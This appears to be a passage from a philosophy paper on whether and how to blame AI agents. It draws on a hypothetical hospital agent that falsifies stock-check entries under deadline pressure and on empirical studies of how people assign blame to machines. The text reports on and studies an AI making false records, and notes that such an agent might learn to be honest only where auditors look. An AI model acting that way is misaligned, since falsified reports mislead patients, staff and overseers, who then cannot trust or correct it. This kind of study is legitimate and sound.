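Suppose a manager orders a junior clerk to record a stock check that nobody did. The clerk might have an excuse if he was afraid of losing his job or reasonably believed that the manager had already checked the shelf. The order wouldn't excuse him if he knew that a patient would probably die.

Fear can excuse the agent only if it can be afraid, and it doesn't need a job to pay rent. Trust may excuse the agent more than it excuses the clerk, because he could go and look at the shelf, while the agent may have no way to check what a user tells it. If a pharmacist falsely assured the agent that she had just counted the stock, most of the blame for the entry would be hers.

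But nobody ordered the hospital agent to falsify anything. A deadline doesn't excuse a false entry, just as a sales target doesn't excuse an employee who invents customers. One could argue that training had made the agent too eager to obey. But a clerk's habit of pleasing his boss explains what he did without excusing it, unless he couldn't resist the habit. The agent's 80 honest entries under the same pressure are some evidence that it could resist its eagerness to obey, though randomness in generating the text might also explain them.

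### What nobody can do with a person

If the hospital has kept all the information the agent had, a tester can put the agent back in the same situation ten thousand times to see how often it lies, which is impossible with a human pharmacist. The agent's 20 false entries in 100 tasks are compatible with an underlying rate of about 13 to 29 percent. If a tester got 2,000 false entries in 10,000 runs, the range would narrow to about 19 to 21 percent. But 10,000 runs of one order measure only how the agent responds to that order. To learn about its character, it would be better to run 100 different orders 100 times each.

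Repetition also lets us check the excuse that an act was a freak lapse. We mostly have to take this excuse on trust from people, because nobody can rerun the moment. If the agent repeated a particular false entry in only 3 of 10,000 runs, the entry was a freak lapse, but if it did so in 9,000, that is how it normally responds to the order.

Running an artificial agent repeatedly raises a difficulty for basic desert. If the same order produces 2,000 false entries and 8,000 honest ones, and the runs differ only in the random choice of words, it is hard to see why only the runs that produced false entries deserve to suffer. People may be like this too, but nobody can rerun a person to find out.

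Because a tester can copy an artificial agent, she can run a nearly perfect controlled experiment. If she assigns a reviewer to half of a thousand copies and none to the rest, any difference between the halves beyond chance must come from the reviewer. Psychologists have to compare groups of different people, as Darley and Batson did with theology students.

But failures by an agent's copies can't help excuse it the way failures by other people can help excuse a person. Nine out of ten late students failed to help the man in the doorway, which suggested that being late makes it hard to help, because the students presumably had different characters. If nine out of ten copies of an agent falsify a record, it may only mean that they all have the same fault, so even a thousand copies may provide little more evidence than one that the situation was hard.

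A hospital could also start a fresh copy of the agent just to punish it. Anyone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer should object to this as much as to jailing a murderer's twin, because the fresh copy would have done nothing.

A reset returns an agent to its starting state, with no memory of earlier tasks. A pharmacist who makes a twentieth false entry after nineteen reprimands shows contempt for the reprimands as well as for the rule. An agent that is reset before each task shows no contempt for earlier reprimands when it makes its twentieth false entry, so it can't be a hardened offender. The reason for leniency towards first offenders doesn't apply to it either, because people hope that one warning will be enough, and the agent won't remember the warning. Resets are also a problem for desert, since people who want a wrongdoer to suffer often want him to understand why, and an agent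 penalised after a reset wouldn't remember the offence.

Finally, developers can edit an agent's dispositions. A person's record is useful evidence because character usually changes slowly. A developer can change an agent overnight, and an update meant to make it faster could also make it less honest, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an old record applies to a new version. Whether an edit excuses what the agent does next depends on the same considerations as with manipulated people. A painless edit would also remove the common defence of harsh treatment that wrongdoers won't reform without it. Only basic desert or the need to warn others could then justify making the agent suffer, if it can suffer. The edited agent also wouldn't deserve the credit that people get for reforming themselves, because the developer made the change.

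### Does blame keep its point?

In this paper, Altehenger and Menges ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems, and they answer by looking at what blame is good for. They don't try to show that AI systems deserve blame. If blaming a new kind of target would do enough of the useful things that blaming people does, there is what they call a pro tanto reason (a reason that others might outweigh) to extend the practice to that target. Their notion of blame includes openly angry blame, silent resentment and calmly ending a friendship.

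They don't rely on retribution, which aims to give the guilty what they deserve, and they reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer harm. They also doubt that blame could harm an AI system. Blame harms its target only if it causes bad experiences, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or reduces the target's quality of life. They think AI systems can have desires, but see no reason to expect that blame would generally frustrate them. For example, the hospital agent might want to finish on time, but a pharmacist's resentment wouldn't slow it down.

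Changing the target's future behaviour is a more promising function of blame. For Schlick, it was the whole point of holding anyone responsible. But blame can change what the hospital agent does beyond a single task only if someone stores the complaint or uses it in retraining. With a mixed agent, they also have to correct the bad disposition without weakening the good one. If they retrain the agent only on the false entries that auditors caught, it may learn to be honest only where auditors look. If they penalise everything it did in those 100 tasks, they may also discourage it from catching dosing errors.

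A critic could say that retraining isn't blame. A technician who adjusts a faulty thermostat changes its future behaviour without blaming it. Altehenger and Menges could answer that blame is often how people notice and report that something needs to change. That is a good reason to have a complaints system, but the case for extending blame to artificial agents is weaker if complaints would work just as well without resentment.

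Blaming one person can also warn others, but the comparison with artificial agents fails here. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, remark that publicly unplugging a guilty robot wouldn't warn other AI systems against doing the same. Such a warning is less necessary for copies of one model, because the developer can change the model they all come from.

Philosophers have suggested that blame also serves to protest, to signal commitment to a norm and to start a moral conversation. Protest and signalling depend less on the target. A patient who went without a drug can protest that nobody should treat her like that, and other people will understand her even if the agent doesn't. A pharmacist who condemns a false entry shows her colleagues that she takes records seriously. Either could blame the developer or the hospital instead, and probably should if blaming the agent would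 distract from the people who could have added a reviewer.

A moral conversation needs a partner who can reply, and an artificial agent can reply, apologise and give reasons, unlike a dog or a thermostat. But a person who apologises usually commits to acting differently next time, and the agent may have forgotten the conversation by then. The reasons it gives may also not be the real causes of what it did. A reproach would start a moral conversation in more than outward form only if the agent remembered it and tended to act on what it had admitted.

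### The retribution gap

Even if retribution is a bad reason to blame machines, people may still want it. Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that when an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. As robots do more of the world's work, they will cause more of its harms, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But Danaher thinks neither will usually deserve it, and he calls this mismatch a retribution gap.

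He gives three kinds of evidence for the desire. People readily see events as the acts of an agent even when they aren't. People in every known society punish, and in experiments they punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves the punishers worse off. They also tend to base the punishment more on how blameworthy the offender was than on what would deter or reform anyone.

Danaher distinguishes this gap from gaps in compensation, which he thinks the law can fill more easily. An insurance fund, or a rule that makes a company pay even when it isn't at fault, can compensate an injured patient, but neither provides a culpable wrongdoer. For Danaher, ordinary negligence isn't enough for retributive blame, which requires someone who intended the harm, was recklessly indifferent to it or was grossly negligent.

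His claim that the makers won't deserve retributive blame is too general for agents with a known bad disposition. If the hospital agent's developer had seen the 20 false entries in testing and released the agent without adding a reviewer, it would have been reckless, and people who want retribution would have someone to direct it at. The gap is more likely where the developer was only a little careless, or where the trigger, like the fishing trip, was hard to guess.

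As Kneer and Christen explain, Danaher worries that people who can't find a deserving target will settle for an undeserving one, or that companies will steer blame towards their machines. He also thinks people could lose trust in the law if it keeps failing to punish anyone. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) mention a possible example of misdirected blame in *Hiding Behind Machines*. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

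Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describes an organisation that blamed its software. In 2020 Stanford's medical centre gave priority doses of Covid vaccine to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while its priority list included some administrators and some remote workers. Its leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" while holding "We don't trust them" signs.

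One response to the gap is to resist the desire for retribution rather than satisfy it. Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) supports this response with a debunking argument, which tries to undermine an intuition by explaining where it comes from. According to Feier and colleagues, he concludes that retributive intuitions can't justify retribution when a machine causes the harm, so people should learn to control them. If he is right, the hospital has to deal with a patient's wish to see someone suffer for the false entry, but that wish isn't a reason to find a culprit.

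### How people in fact blame machines

Stuart and Kneer tested how willing people are to blame a machine. They analysed answers from 513 people in the United States, each of whom read one version of a story about a farm where Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season makes many local people ill or heavy rain prevents any harm. Readers rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

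Knowledge had the largest effect on blame, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation (a partial eta squared of 0.219, which measures a factor's share after setting the other factors aside). Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot accounted for about 4 percent, and made no significant difference to how wrong people thought the action was. When Stuart and Kneer offered more cautious wordings, such as that the robot merely "had information", people didn't prefer them for the robot any more than for the human.

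Oddly, people blamed the robot less when its action caused harm than when it didn't. This difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm prompts people to look for a human culprit. They also warn that a robot that learned from people's blame could come to prefer riskier actions.

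Kneer and Christen used a story closer to the case of a subordinate. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot is either an experienced human or an AI system. The 307 participants came from the United States (103), Japan (87) and Germany (117), and each read one version. They thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The table gives these differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

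| Country | Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | General more responsible when the pilot is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Even so, people didn't treat the AI pilot as a mere tool. Its average rating for moral responsibility was above the middle of the scale overall, though not significantly so in Japan. The average for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions, as if people had shifted some of the responsibility from the pilot to the general. Theorists disagree about whether it makes sense to hold such systems morally responsible, although Kneer and Christen call it uncontroversial that it doesn't. Altehenger and her colleagues argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy and that there is a reason to blame them.

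Joo asked whether people blame an AI system more when they think it has a mind. In her first study, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They assigned the AI about 8 percent on average. People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it more responsibility, with correlations of 0.36 for abilities like planning and 0.39 for feelings and personality.

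In the second study, with 163 people, Joo gave the AI a name, a height, hobbies and a dog in one version of the story. The AI's average fault rating rose from 2.36 to 3.03 out of 7, a small effect (f² = 0.03). The ratings for the programmer and the company didn't fall. In the third study, with 101 people, a similar description raised the AI's share of responsibility from 5.8 to 10.2 percent (d = 0.35) and lowered the company's from 29.5 to 23.2 percent (d = 0.34).

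The evidence that a human-like AI protects its company from blame is weak. The company's share of the blame fell only in the studies where the shares had to add up to 100 percent, so blaming the AI more meant blaming someone else less. The differences in the third study are significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference in only one direction. In all three studies, people blamed the AI less than the human parties.

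Feier and colleagues used real money instead of stories in a German laboratory experiment. The 149 participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. One randomly chosen answer decided whether a third person got a bonus, and that person could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 4 euros.

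After a bad result, decision-makers in the algorithm group got an average of 85 cents if they had relied on themselves and 1.30 euros if they had delegated. The difference was significant (p = 0.041), with a small implied standardised effect of about 0.24. In the group with human delegates, the averages were 73 and 83 cents, and the difference wasn't significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people to evade punishment. But they didn't directly test whether the 45-cent advantage of delegating to an algorithm was larger than the 10-cent advantage of delegating to a person, and a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Participants also didn't delegate significantly more often to the algorithm (56 percent) than to another person (46 percent), so they don't seem to have counted on the advantage.

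None of these experiments varied the agent's past good or bad conduct. Stuart and Kneer varied who Jarvis was, what he knew and what happened. Kneer and Christen varied only who flew the plane, and Joo varied how human the AI seemed. Feier and colleagues showed participants how many errors a delegate tended to make, but they deliberately gave the algorithm the same error rate as the people in the room. A study of mixed dispositions would have to describe the same false entry each time and change only the agent's past record. For instance, some participants would learn of 979 honest entries, and others would also learn where the 21 false ones fell.

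Even a study like that wouldn't settle who is blameworthy. Stuart and Kneer say as much about their own results, and Feier and colleagues note that people can punish without any regard for morality. In Joo's second study, people blamed an AI more after reading that it was tall, had a dog and liked hiking, none of which bears on whether it did wrong. So the facts that change people's verdicts may not justify them. If readers who heard about the 30 dosing errors blamed the hospital agent half as much, the hospital could predict fewer complaints, but someone would still have to explain why catching a dosing error is a reason to forgive a false stock check.
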